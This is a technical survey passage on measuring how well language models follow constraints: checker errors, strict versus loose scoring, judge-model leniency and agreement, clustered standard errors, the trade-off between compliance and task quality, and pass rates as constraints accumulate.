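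Models can fail a two-hop question even when they are given the facts they need. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave models two documents and a question that needed both. For example, one document identifies Shirley Temple as the star of a film, and the other gives the government post she later held. The researchers also asked about each half of the question separately. Gemma-3-27B answered both halves correctly for up to 18% of the full questions it got wrong.

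The model also sometimes answered the whole question correctly but failed a separate question about its first half. This happened in up to 33% of correct answers when the documents were in more than one language. The model may have used the first document without being able to state the intermediate answer when asked, so failing the separate question doesn't prove that it skipped that step.

Meng and colleagues then took the questions that Gemma-3-27B got wrong even though it could answer both halves separately. They gave it the two smaller questions in order, then repeated them with its answers before asking the full question. This raised the average word overlap with the correct answer from 7.2% to 39.8%. Ordinary users would have to write the smaller questions themselves, but they can often skip the first hop by naming its result, as in "Reply in Portuguese".

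Chat models that reason before answering can first write "Brazil, so Portuguese" and then respond as if the prompt had asked for Portuguese. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that leading models answered two-hop questions more accurately with written reasoning than without it. The low scores above therefore apply mainly to models with reasoning switched off, and evaluators should report whether it was on.

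Unlike a factual question, which needs only a single answer, a reply-language constraint applies to every sentence. A model can work out that Brazil's language is Portuguese and still switch to English halfway through. Such a switch suggests that the model got the first step right but didn't keep to Portuguese, while a reply entirely in Spanish suggests that it got the first step wrong. A reply entirely in English is harder to interpret, so the evaluator can compare it with the model's response to "Reply in Portuguese" on the same task.

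## Checking compliance by program and by judge model

A program can check a constraint if the verdict depends only on the response text and on values in the constraint, such as a number or a banned word. Vasileva included only such constraints in CSE. This excluded candidates such as keeping a formal tone throughout, introducing a new argument in every paragraph, and being factually accurate. A person or a judge model has to check these.

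| Added to "Suggest ways to save water" | Who can decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Use no commas | Program | It only has to search for one character |
| List exactly five bulleted options | Program | It can count markers, but not distinct ideas |
| Reply in Spanish | Program | A language detector is usually right, except on short or mixed text |
| Keep a playful tone | Judge model or person | No list of words defines playfulness |
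| Then name the cheapest option | Judge model or person | The answer depends on what the options cost |

A single request can need both methods. ComplexIF has a second set of 1,471 tasks with 10,003 yes-or-no requirements. Programs check 2,044 of these, and judge models check the rest. In one task, the model plays a social media adviser whose knowledge ends in early 2023. A program checks for an emoji, and a judge model decides whether the tone is playful and whether the adviser admits the limits of its knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro met the first two requirements but failed the third because it presented its advice as current for June 2024.

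### IFEval's strict and loose checks

Even simple constraints have borderline cases. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may use Markdown to bold the sentence, writing `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The strict check fails this response because the asterisks interrupt the exact phrase it searches for.

The loose check can drop the first line, the last line or both, and it can also remove the asterisks, which makes eight versions of the response, including the original. Here, removing the asterisks restores the phrase, so the response passes.

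The loose check is not always closer to what the user wanted:

| Constraint | Response | Strict | Loose | Does the user get what they asked for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End with "P.S. I do like the cake" | The sentence is in bold | Fail | Pass | Almost certainly |
| Use no commas | The only comma is in an opening line, "Sure, here it is:" | Fail | Pass | Only if the user can drop that line |
| At most 50 words | 58 words, 12 of them in the last line | Fail | Pass | No |

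Zhou and colleagues therefore offer the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. In their results, GPT-4's all-constraints pass rate was 2.4 points (13 prompts) higher under the loose score, and PaLM 2 S's was 3.9 points (21 prompts) higher.

The choice between strict and loose checks can matter more when comparing models. Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on the 300 prompts of IFBench. Gemma 4 12B passed 37.0% of prompts on the strict check and 43.0% on the loose one, while Qwen3.5 27B passed 44.0% and 44.7%. The gap between the two models shrank from 7 points to 1.7, so most of it came from Gemma responses that pass once markup or the first or last line is removed.

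### Errors in the programs

The loose check forgives only the deviations that its designers expected. Vasileva audited an earlier version of CSE, with 30 constraint types, and disputed 5,733 of its 55,962 failures, or 10.2%. These were the largest groups:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about the constraint | 3,721 | An essay without the letter "j" ends with a note that it avoids the letter "j" |
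| Markup | 892 | The checker reads a heading symbol as the first letter of a sentence |
| Code blocks | 503 | Full stops inside the code count as the ends of sentences |
| Numbered lists | 379 | "1." counts as a sentence |
| Puzzles with several solutions | 234 | The checker accepts only one of the correct answers |

The 10.2% may overstate the errors. The instruction banned the letter anywhere in the response, "no exceptions", so failing an essay for its closing note is defensible, but it gives a misleading picture of what the model can do. Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on this constraint.

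Some checker errors appear only when constraints are combined. One CSE constraint requires a numbered list in a certain order, and another bans digits. Models that wrote "one. Mouse, two. Rabbit" met both, but the list checker recognised only digits. Testing each checker on its own would not have revealed this error, which makes compliance seem to fall faster than it does as constraints are added.

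### Finding the answer in the response

The current version of CSE tells models to put the final answer between two tags. The checkers score only the text between them, so notes and written reasoning don't affect the score. This change and a step that removes markup address the two largest groups in the table.

But the program that extracts the answer can also fail. Some responses quoted the instruction about the tags before answering, and the program took the text from the quotation instead of the answer. This affected at least 7,581 checks. When a response to a logic puzzle contained several blocks of data, the program read from the start of the first block to the end of the last. Correcting this error alone would raise DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate on the puzzles from 15% to 59%. Vasileva fixed both problems and rescored the responses before the final analysis. A problem with ordered lists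 remains and accounts for about 27% of the failures sampled for that constraint.

If a response has no tags, CSE scores all of it, including any reasoning. Twelve of the 15 models used the tags at least 90% of the time. The table compares the other three with Llama 3.1 405B, which always used them:

| Model | Used the tags | Per-constraint pass rate | All-constraints pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
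| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 42.1% | 39.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67% | 15.5% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 46.4% | 12.4% |

The two pass rates are nearly equal for Gemini and DeepSeek. This suggests that constraints tend to fail together within a response, since scattered misses would lower the all-constraints rate much more. Vasileva draws the same conclusion and calls the small gaps "tag-compliance artifacts". When the checkers score pages of reasoning as if they were the answer, most constraints fail at once.

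The pooled rates are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they weight prompts differently. A prompt with twelve constraints counts twelve times in the per-constraint rate but once in the all-constraints rate. Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 prompts that have one constraint each. On another 100 prompts with twelve constraints each, it meets 12% of the constraints but never all twelve in the same prompt. Its per-constraint rate is 224 out of 1,300, or 17%, while its all-constraints rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%.

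DeepSeek's results resemble this example. It met 80.8% of constraints on prompts with one constraint and 11.6% on prompts with twelve, so the weighting alone would bring its two pooled rates closer together. Gemini passed 90.5% of the single-constraint prompts even though it used the tags in less than half of its responses overall, so missing tags must have been rarer on those prompts or often harmless, as they are when a response contains only the answer. A better test would compare the two rates at each number of constraints, separately for responses with and without tags.

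The limit on output length can cause similar failures. Raising Claude 4.7 Opus's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. The published ranking uses the higher limit for this model and 4,096 for the others, so it does not compare them on equal terms.

### GPT-4o as a judge on ManyIFEval

ManyIFEval shows how far a judge can err on constraints that programs can check. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the responses and compared its all-constraints pass rates with those from the programs:

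| Constraints | Program | GPT-4o as judge | Inflation | Share of failing responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% | 24.1 points | 57% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% | 44.4 points | 56% |

The last column follows from the others. Let *P* be the true pass rate, *J* the judge's pass rate, and *f* the share of failing responses that the judge passes. If the judge never fails a correct response,

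$$J = P + f(1-P)\qquad\text{so}\qquad f=\frac{J-P}{1-P}$$

If the judge does fail some correct responses, it must pass even more of the failing ones to reach the same total.

Since *f* is almost the same in both rows, the inflation grows mainly because more responses fail at ten constraints, so there are more failures for the judge to miss. The decline also looks flatter because, by the same formula, a constant *f* multiplies any drop in the true rate by 1 − *f*, here about 0.44. The true rate fell by 36.1 points between five and ten constraints, but the judge's rate fell by only 15.8. An evaluator who relied on GPT-4o would conclude that models cope with ten constraints fairly well.

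A constant *f* also suggests that the judge was worse at detecting individual violations with ten constraints than with five. A failing response to ten constraints usually breaks more of them, and the judge needs to detect only one violation to fail it. If the judge had checked each constraint equally well in both cases, it should have caught a larger share of the failing responses at ten.

Harada and colleagues list a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and newer judges probably make fewer errors. Any judge that overlooks violations will still flatten the curve somewhat. An evaluator can estimate *f* from a sample of human-labeled responses and recover the true rate as (*J* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). Because *f* may change with the number of constraints, the evaluator should take a separate sample at each number.

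### Three judges on the same responses

When no program can decide a constraint, evaluators can at least compare several judges. Xu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B score the same saved responses from 14 models. The scores below are all-constraints pass rates for five of those models:

| Model tested | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge | GPT-OSS 120B as judge |
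|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.8% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 61.5% | 56.8% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 55.3% | 48.0% | 55.5% |

The three judges' scores for the same model differed by 7.1 points on average and by up to 8.7. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. When the three judges' scores were averaged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, by only 1.8 points. Using a lenient judge for one model and a strict judge for another could easily reverse their order.

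The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. A judge that is equally lenient towards every model raises all the scores without changing the order.

Leniency was not quite equal, however. Xu and colleagues checked whether GPT-OSS 120B favoured its own responses and found no clear sign of it. GPT-OSS scored itself 2.8 points higher than the other two judges did on average, but the difference was even larger for two unrelated Qwen models. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 scored itself 8.3 points higher, its largest difference for any of the 14 models. Its second largest, 8.0 points, was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4.7. This doesn't prove favouritism, since the difference for Gemma 4 12B was 6.5, but it is a good reason not to rely on a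 single judge from the same developer as a tested model.

### Agreement beyond chance

Any two of the judges agreed on 93% to 95% of the individual requirements. Chance could account for much of this agreement, because about 90% of these requirements passed under every judge. Two judges that each passed 90% of requirements at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 for two passes plus 0.1 × 0.1 for two failures).

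Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 agreed on 94.5% of requirements, with about 85% expected by chance. Their agreement was about 9.5 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 15, which gives a kappa of about 0.64.

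| Judges | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 94.5% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | 92.7% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-OSS 120B | 93.1% | 0.53 |

These values indicate moderate agreement. Even the closest pair disagreed on about one requirement in 18. If those disagreements were spread evenly, about a quarter of tasks, with five or so judged requirements each, would have at least one. A single verdict is therefore much less reliable than an average over thousands.

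### Judges compared with people

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so testing a judge's accuracy requires human labels. An early test was LLMBar, the set of 419 response pairs from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Human experts agreed on the better response 94% of the time. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose correctly in 93.5% of the 100 ordinary pairs but averaged 73.1% across the four groups of pairs designed to mislead. Adding rules to the prompt, along with criteria and a sample answer that GPT-4 wrote itself, raised that average to 82.8%.

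Judges based on ChatGPT, LLaMA-2-Chat and Falcon did worse than random guessing on the misleading pairs. ChatGPT's result was partly due to the design, because most of these pairs went through a filter that removed those ChatGPT usually judged correctly.

Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) report that newer judges have nearly saturated LLMBar. Their harder test, *IF-RewardBench*, has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses. People marked whether each response met each constraint. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint the other meets and at least one more. The judges had to rank up to eight responses to the same instruction.

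The score is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of 22 judges, scored 0.609, while human annotators who had not helped build the test scored 0.755. Without ties, these scores would mean about 80% and 88% of pairs were in the right order. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.395, and none of the models built specifically to score responses exceeded 0.2.

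The judge models' main weakness was overlooking violations. Wen and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a judge misses violations or raises false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.681 and people scored 0.744, but Qwen 2.5 72B scored only 0.251. Qwen scored 0.840 on recognising constraints that had been met, but about 75% of the constraints were met, so a judge that approved everything would score around 0.85.

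Several of the other findings can help in choosing a judging method:

- Most judges ranked responses better when they checked a list of constraints one by one than when they compared whole responses. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 0.288 on whole responses.
- Judges were more accurate on numbers and format than on style or an assumed situation. GPT-4o's errors on ManyIFEval show that the easier kinds can still go badly wrong.
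- Accuracy fell as instructions gained more constraints, and also when the responses came from stronger models.
- Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the open model GLM-4.6 from 0.422 to 0.484, but more votes brought no further gain. Voting removes random errors, not mistakes that a judge makes every time.

### Tests to run before trusting a score

An evaluator should test each checker on responses with known verdicts before using it. The test responses should include wrong answers that look right and correct answers in unusual forms, such as those with bold text, headings, numbered lists, code or closing remarks. Combinations of constraints need their own tests. After the first real run, a person should read a sample of both failures and passes, especially near misses.

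Saving all raw responses also helps, because they can then be rescored with a corrected checker without rerunning the models. Checkers can change between versions. When Xu and colleagues updated theirs to the latest IFBench code, three of the reference answers that had shown their tasks to be solvable no longer passed.

Evaluators also need a rule for missing or incomplete responses. Xu and colleagues count empty and cut-off responses as failures. Vasileva left out 397 prompts for Claude 4.7 Opus, mostly because a safety filter had blocked them. Either rule can be reasonable, but evaluators should report which one they use and how many responses it affects.

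A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so running each prompt several times gives a steadier result. But when Vasileva drew five responses per prompt from three models, the same failures tended to recur even though the texts almost always differed. An evaluator therefore learns much less from five runs of 50 prompts than from one run of 250 prompts.

Prompts that share a base task cause a similar problem. The usual standard error treats every prompt as independent, but if a model finds one topic difficult, it may fail several versions of that task. With *m* prompts per base task and a correlation of *ρ* between their results, the standard error grows by a factor of about

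$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In ManyIFEval, *m*, the number of related prompts in each group, is 10. If a model passes half of the 2,160 prompts, the usual formula gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the correct figure is about 1.8. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites work by Miller in which correcting for related questions made the standard error up to three times as large.

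The correction is unnecessary when an evaluator uses ManyIFEval results for only one number of constraints, because each base task then appears only once. It is needed when the evaluator pools results across different numbers of constraints, several wordings or repeated runs. In statistical software, the result is usually called a clustered standard error, with the base task as the cluster.

To compare two conditions, the evaluator should calculate the difference within each base task. Suppose a model meets the item count on 45 of 50 tasks when it is the only constraint, but on 35 when two other constraints are added. If the model newly fails the item count on 12 tasks and newly meets it on two, the drop is 20 points with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Treating the two sets of results as independent would give a margin of about 15 points.

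## Scoring the quality of the answer apart from compliance

An evaluator who checks both compliance and task success can sort every response into one of four outcomes. The seven-item English list about saving water was correct only, and the empty Spanish list was compliant only. Suppose two systems each answer 100 prompts:

| Outcome | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and compliant | 65 | 40 |
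| Correct only | 5 | 30 |
| Compliant only | 5 | 30 |
| Neither | 25 | 0 |
| **Total correct** | 70 | 70 |
| **Total compliant** | 70 | 70 |

Both systems have 70% task success and 70% compliance, but a user who needs both gets a usable response 65 times from A and only 40 times from B. If *T* is the rate of task success and *C* the rate of compliance, joint success *J* can lie anywhere in the range

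$$\max(0,\;T+C-1)\;\le\;J\;\le\;\min(T,\,C)$$

which here runs from 40% to 70%. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, *J* would be *T* × *C*, or 49%. System A is well above that, so its failures tend to occur together, as they do when a model refuses or runs out of tokens. System B is below it, which suggests that meeting the constraints gets in the way of the task.

The main score in *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of software tool use under constraints, counts a response only if it solves every part of the request and satisfies every constraint. A stricter version also fails responses that break a constraint and then correct the mistake. The models tested include Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Vasileva notes that none exceeded 20% under strict adherence. A joint score alone doesn't show whether the models failed the tasks or the constraints, so evaluators should report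 all four combinations of task success or failure and constraint compliance or violation.

### StyleMBPP: correct programs that break the rules

StyleMBPP is the set of 500 Python problems to which Harada and colleagues added style rules. Each problem appears with one to six of these:

- Include the MIT License notice, a standard copyright text.
- Indent with exactly two spaces.
- Describe the purpose of every function in a comment called a docstring.
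- Avoid comparing values directly with True, False or None.
- Keep every line to 79 characters.
- Use variable names of at least three characters.

As the number of rules rose, the share of programs that passed the test cases stayed fairly stable, but the share that passed and also met every rule fell sharply. Almost all of that drop came from programs breaking the rules.

Most of the drop in compliance came from one rule, the line limit. When it was the only rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet met it 97% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 99%. With all six rules, they met it 2% and 20% of the time. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are weak evidence about current models, but the pattern is still a reason to interpret such a drop carefully.

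The results fit a clash between the line limit and one other rule. If a program picks *k* of the six rules at random, the chance that the set does not contain both rules of a given pair is 1 − *k*(*k* − 1)/30. The last row of the table shows this chance, and the other rows show the all-constraints pass rates:

| Number of rules | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 84% | 67% | 48% | 29% | 1% |
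| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 79% | 68% | 45% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 86% | 76% | 72% | 68% | 68% |
| Sets without the pair | 100% | 93% | 80% | 60% | 33% | 0% |

Claude's scores follow the last row closely. The licence is a likely cause, because its usual layout includes a line of 78 characters, and turning that line into a Python comment adds two more, making 80. Harada and colleagues do not test this explanation. GPT-4o met all six rules 68% of the time, so the rules are compatible, but a model that pastes in the licence without rewrapping it would fail every time. A steep fall can therefore come from two rules that are hard to satisfy together, rather than from a general difficulty with following six.

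### SustainScore: testing solved tasks again

StyleMBPP suggests that constraints do little harm to the task itself. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, reach the opposite conclusion with a measure called SustainScore. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give a model tasks with known answers and keep only the ones it solves.
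2. Find features that each successful answer already has. Scripts extract its length and keywords, and a language model describes its method, style and structure.
3. Turn these features into five constraints, one of each kind, and add them to the original task.
4. Run the model again and check whether the answer is still correct. Compliance does not count.

Let *S* be the set of solved tasks, *C<sub>x</sub>* the constraints for task *x*, and *M*(*x* + *C<sub>x</sub>*) the model's answer to the task with its constraints. *J<sub>x</sub>* is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The score is

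$$\text{SustainScore}=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}J_x\bigl(M(x+C_x)\bigr)$$

A model that lost nothing when the constraints were added would score 100%. The constraints should not make the task unsolvable, because the model's first answer already met them. Qi and colleagues checked 200 constraints by hand and found that 97.5% matched the original answer. If the errors are spread evenly, about one prompt in eight has at least one constraint that does not match the original answer.

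The tests used 1,000 maths problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions and 319 coding problems. These are the results for five of the 21 models:

| Model | Maths | Multi-hop questions | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 85.0% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8% | 83.2% | 84.7% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 73.0% | 86.6% | 81.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.3% | 83.6% | 50.8% | 76.3% |
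| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9% | 66.5% | 38.2% | 64.9% |

GPT-4.1 mini failed almost half of the coding problems that it had just solved. The code results need some caution, though, because five of the six largest or best-known models, including GPT-4.1 mini, have exactly the same accuracy without constraints (77.1%), which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Qi and colleagues read 50 failures and found two main types. In a reasoning error, the model gets the problem wrong. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, then added them up to 86 instead of 122. In an output specification error, the solution is right but its form is wrong. One constraint required Gemini 2.5 Flash to use the word "close" in its function or variable names. Gemini added the word to the name of the required function, so the tests could not find the function, although the logic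 was correct. On maths, models that answered directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reasoned first made more output specification errors.

The team also examined attention, the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens when it produces the next one. At each step, they took the smallest set of tokens that received half of the attention and measured how overrepresented the constraints were in it. In maths tasks on seven models, failed answers scored higher on this measure than successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. Too much attention to the constraints may have disrupted the reasoning, as Qi and colleagues suggest. But a model whose reasoning is already failing may also attend more to the constraints, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

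### How much of the loss is ordinary variation?

SustainScore can only fall. It leaves out tasks that the model failed at first, so it never counts those that the model would solve with the constraints. It also selects some lucky successes. Suppose small changes in wording can tip a model's answer either way, and let *p* be the chance that it solves a given task in a random wording. Among the tasks it solves once, the expected success rate on a second wording is

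$$\frac{\text{average of }p^2}{\text{average of }p}$$

If a model always solves half of the tasks and solves the other half 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.68/0.80, or 85%. The model would seem to lose 15% of its ability even if the new wording did no harm.

Qi and colleagues do not report repeated runs of the same prompts. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its top-ranked token each time, so identical prompts should give nearly identical answers. A better control is a prompt with new wording and no new constraints, and they did run one on maths to rule out an effect of length. A language model expanded each problem to the length of the constrained version without changing its meaning:

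| Model | Longer wording, no constraints | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 87.2% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7% | 91.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2% | 90.3% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5% | 91.3% |

On maths, longer wording without any constraints lowers scores by an average of 5.4 points, about half the 10.6-point loss with constraints. Qi and colleagues nevertheless call this loss negligible. There is no such control for multi-hop questions or code, where the losses are much larger.

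A second comparison points the same way. Qi and colleagues also tested the 15 smaller models with a single constraint. Averaging over the five kinds of constraint gives these scores:

| Task | One constraint | Five constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 89.4% | 87.0% |
| Multi-hop questions | 74.0% | 68.4% |
| Code | 80.2% | 63.9% |

On maths and multi-hop questions, about four-fifths of the drop in score appears with the first constraint. Much of that drop could come from changing the prompt at all, but the constraint itself could also be responsible for most of it. On code, adding four more constraints lowers the score by another 16 points, which is much stronger evidence that the constraints themselves interfere with the answer.

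*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), a study of requests for formats such as JSON and LaTeX, shows a large difference between counting losses and counting net change. Six open models averaged 61.5% accuracy when they could answer freely. Requesting a format turned about 24% of their correct answers into wrong ones, a loss of roughly 15 points, yet overall accuracy fell by only about 4 points. Wrong answers that became right must have offset most of the loss. A score like SustainScore would include the 24% but not the gains.

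### Format rules on harder tasks

A third study, *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026), varies the difficulty of the task and measures both compliance and answer quality. It adds a second request to each of 90 IFEval prompts: a trivia question, a multiple-choice question, a newspaper article to summarise, or one or more problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Programs checked compliance for three models from 2025 or earlier.

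Mittal summarises the drop in compliance as 2% to 21%, while the detailed results range from 1.1 to 19.5 percentage points. Compliance by OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, fell from 86.1% to 83.6% with one added GSM8K problem and to 66.7% with five. DeepSeek-V3.1 complied more often with three problems than with one, so harder additions did not always reduce compliance more.

Some of the failures are arguable because the prompt attached the constraint to its first request, but the checker applied it to the whole response. One prompt asked for exactly three dog names in bullet points, then posed a problem about balloons. The model gave three names and set out its arithmetic in four more bullets, so the checker counted seven. Another prompt asked for a song that ended with "Peace!" and no further words, followed by a news summary. The song ended that way, but the response failed because the summary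 came after it.

Mittal sorted 187 failures in which the model did the added task correctly. In about 90% of them, the model followed the constraint in one part of the response but not throughout. This is a real failure when the prompt bans commas in the entire response. When the prompt asks for three bullets in a list of names, the evaluator should specify which part of the response the count covers.

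Mittal also reports that adding a format constraint cut o4-mini's accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to 27%. The two figures come from different tasks, as the full results show:

| Task | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, no constraint | 93.3% | 87.8% | 94.4% |
| One problem, one constraint | 85.9% | 84.4% | 83.3% |
| Three problems, one constraint | 26.7% | 76.7% | 64.4% |
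| Five problems, one constraint | 53.7% | 77.8% | 61.1% |

The 93% is for one problem without a constraint, and the 27% is for three problems with a constraint. Adding a constraint to a single problem lowers the score from 93.3% to 85.9%. Three problems were not tested without a constraint, so it is unclear how much of the rest of the drop comes from the constraint. Oddly, o4-mini also did twice as well on five problems as on three. The scoring may be at fault, because the program takes the last number in a response as the answer, which is a poor rule when a response contains several answers.

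### Why the studies disagree about harm to the task

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. StyleMBPP measures net change over all problems, SustainScore counts only losses, and Mittal's headline figure compares unequal tasks. In like-for-like comparisons, the harm is usually real but much smaller than in the most striking results.

The difficulty of the task also matters. StyleMBPP uses short, basic problems, such as sorting an array, and its rules mostly govern layout. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) added similar rules to practical programming tasks and contest problems, and tested 31 models. With five rules, task success fell by an average of about 6% of its original value on the practical tasks and 7% on the contest problems. A model that had solved 50% of the tasks would then solve about 47%.

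Results vary widely around the average. With five rules, Claude 4 Opus did 2% better on the practical tasks but 9% worse on the contest problems, while Kimi K2 did 2% worse on the practical tasks and 16% worse on the contest problems. The choice of rules probably adds to the harm, because Zhong and colleagues removed rules that a test model followed over 90% of the time without any loss of task success, and kept those that were harder to follow or damaged the code. Ordinary style rules may therefore do less harm.

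A constraint is more likely to harm an answer when it affects the part being tested. A required docstring doesn't change what the program does, but a required keyword can end up in a function name. In SustainScore's tests with one constraint, the smaller models still solved 87.4% of the coding tasks they had previously solved when given a structure constraint, but only 70.0% when given a keyword constraint.

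Results also differ by model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, format requests lowered the average accuracy of the six open models by 0.9 to 6.6 points when no software enforced the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5, but the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Other studies also disagree. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites several that found a loss and one causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

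Scoring errors can show a loss in answer quality where none exists. Lee and colleagues found that their scoring program missed correct maths answers when the markup around them changed. When they switched to a judge model that compared each answer with the reference, the measured loss shrank. Task scorers, like compliance checkers, therefore need to be tested on unusually formatted answers.

### Quality without test cases

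When a judge scores the quality of an answer, as with the advice about saving water, it may react to the visible effects of a constraint instead of the content. Lee and colleagues tested for this with texts that models had written in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. A judge scored each text as written and again with the markup removed. Qwen3-8B scored 13.7 points below its unformatted writing with the markup and 10.1 points below after it was removed, so most of the loss was in the writing itself.

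For item counts and reply languages, the evaluator should likewise show the judge the base task without the added constraints, and tell it not to let the number of items or the language affect the quality score. Five items can still contain less useful advice than eight, but that loss is a real effect of the constraint.

### What training on constraints does to quality

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* reports how rewards for passing checkers changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3. The team trained it on prompts with constraints and rewarded it for each one it met. In a separate run, they added a second reward from a model that predicts human preferences:

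| Test | Before | After constraint training | With preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% | 30% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (judged quality) | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 84.3% | 83.2% | not reported |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 68.7% | 66.4% | not reported |

Judged quality fell by more than a third, while accuracy on questions with one right answer barely changed. An evaluator who tested only maths and multiple-choice questions would miss most of the decline. The fall in quality was on AlpacaEval 2, which consists of general requests, so the difficulty of obeying a constraint in the same prompt does not fully explain it.

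An extreme example is a maths question about the best price for flowers, with a minimum length of 972 words and several required keywords. The trained model's response repeatedly lists the keywords in bold. The paper also reports that GPT-4.1, when judging how well responses answered the prompts with the constraints removed, preferred the model from before training. This result is weaker evidence because a judge that cannot see a constraint will mark down any awkwardness the constraint required, and the trained model met more constraints.

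In the run with the preference reward, a response that met a constraint earned an extra point if the preference model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point if it didn't. This restored most of the lost quality but erased about three-quarters of the IFBench gain. For this model, at least, the choice of reward determined how much quality was lost in gaining compliance.

### How users weigh the two

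Human votes give a rough idea of how much compliance and task success each matter. Zhong and colleagues compared models' scores with their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two responses. Its coding section has over 800,000 votes. A weighted mix of the compliance and task success scores correlated better with the ratings than either score alone. For practical programming, the best mix gave compliance a weight of 40% by one measure of correlation and 70% by another. On its own, compliance correlated better with the ratings than task success did for practical programming, but worse for contest problems.

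These correlations compare whole models, so they do not show how a user would judge one response that is correct but breaks a rule. The best weight also changes from 40% to 70% depending on the statistic used. A fixed formula for combining the two scores would be hard to defend on this evidence, but readers can apply their own weights to the four counts.

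## How compliance falls as constraints accumulate

A model that meets a single constraint 95% of the time can fail most prompts that contain ten. As constraints are added, the share of individual constraints met usually falls slowly, but the share of responses that meet every constraint falls much faster because one miss fails the whole response. Published limits on how many constraints a model can handle range from one to several hundred, depending largely on which of these rates the evaluator uses and how hard the constraints are.

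### ManyIFEval: one to ten constraints

Harada and colleagues ran ManyIFEval, which repeats the same base tasks at every number of constraints, on ten models from 2024 and early 2025. All columns except the last give the all-constraints pass rate:

| Model | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | Per-constraint rate at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 95% | 90% | 83% | 78% | 98% |
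| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 88% | 72% | 67% | 48% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 81% | 71% | 59% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 73% | 57% | 39% | 21% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 71% | 40% | 19% | 2% | 75% |
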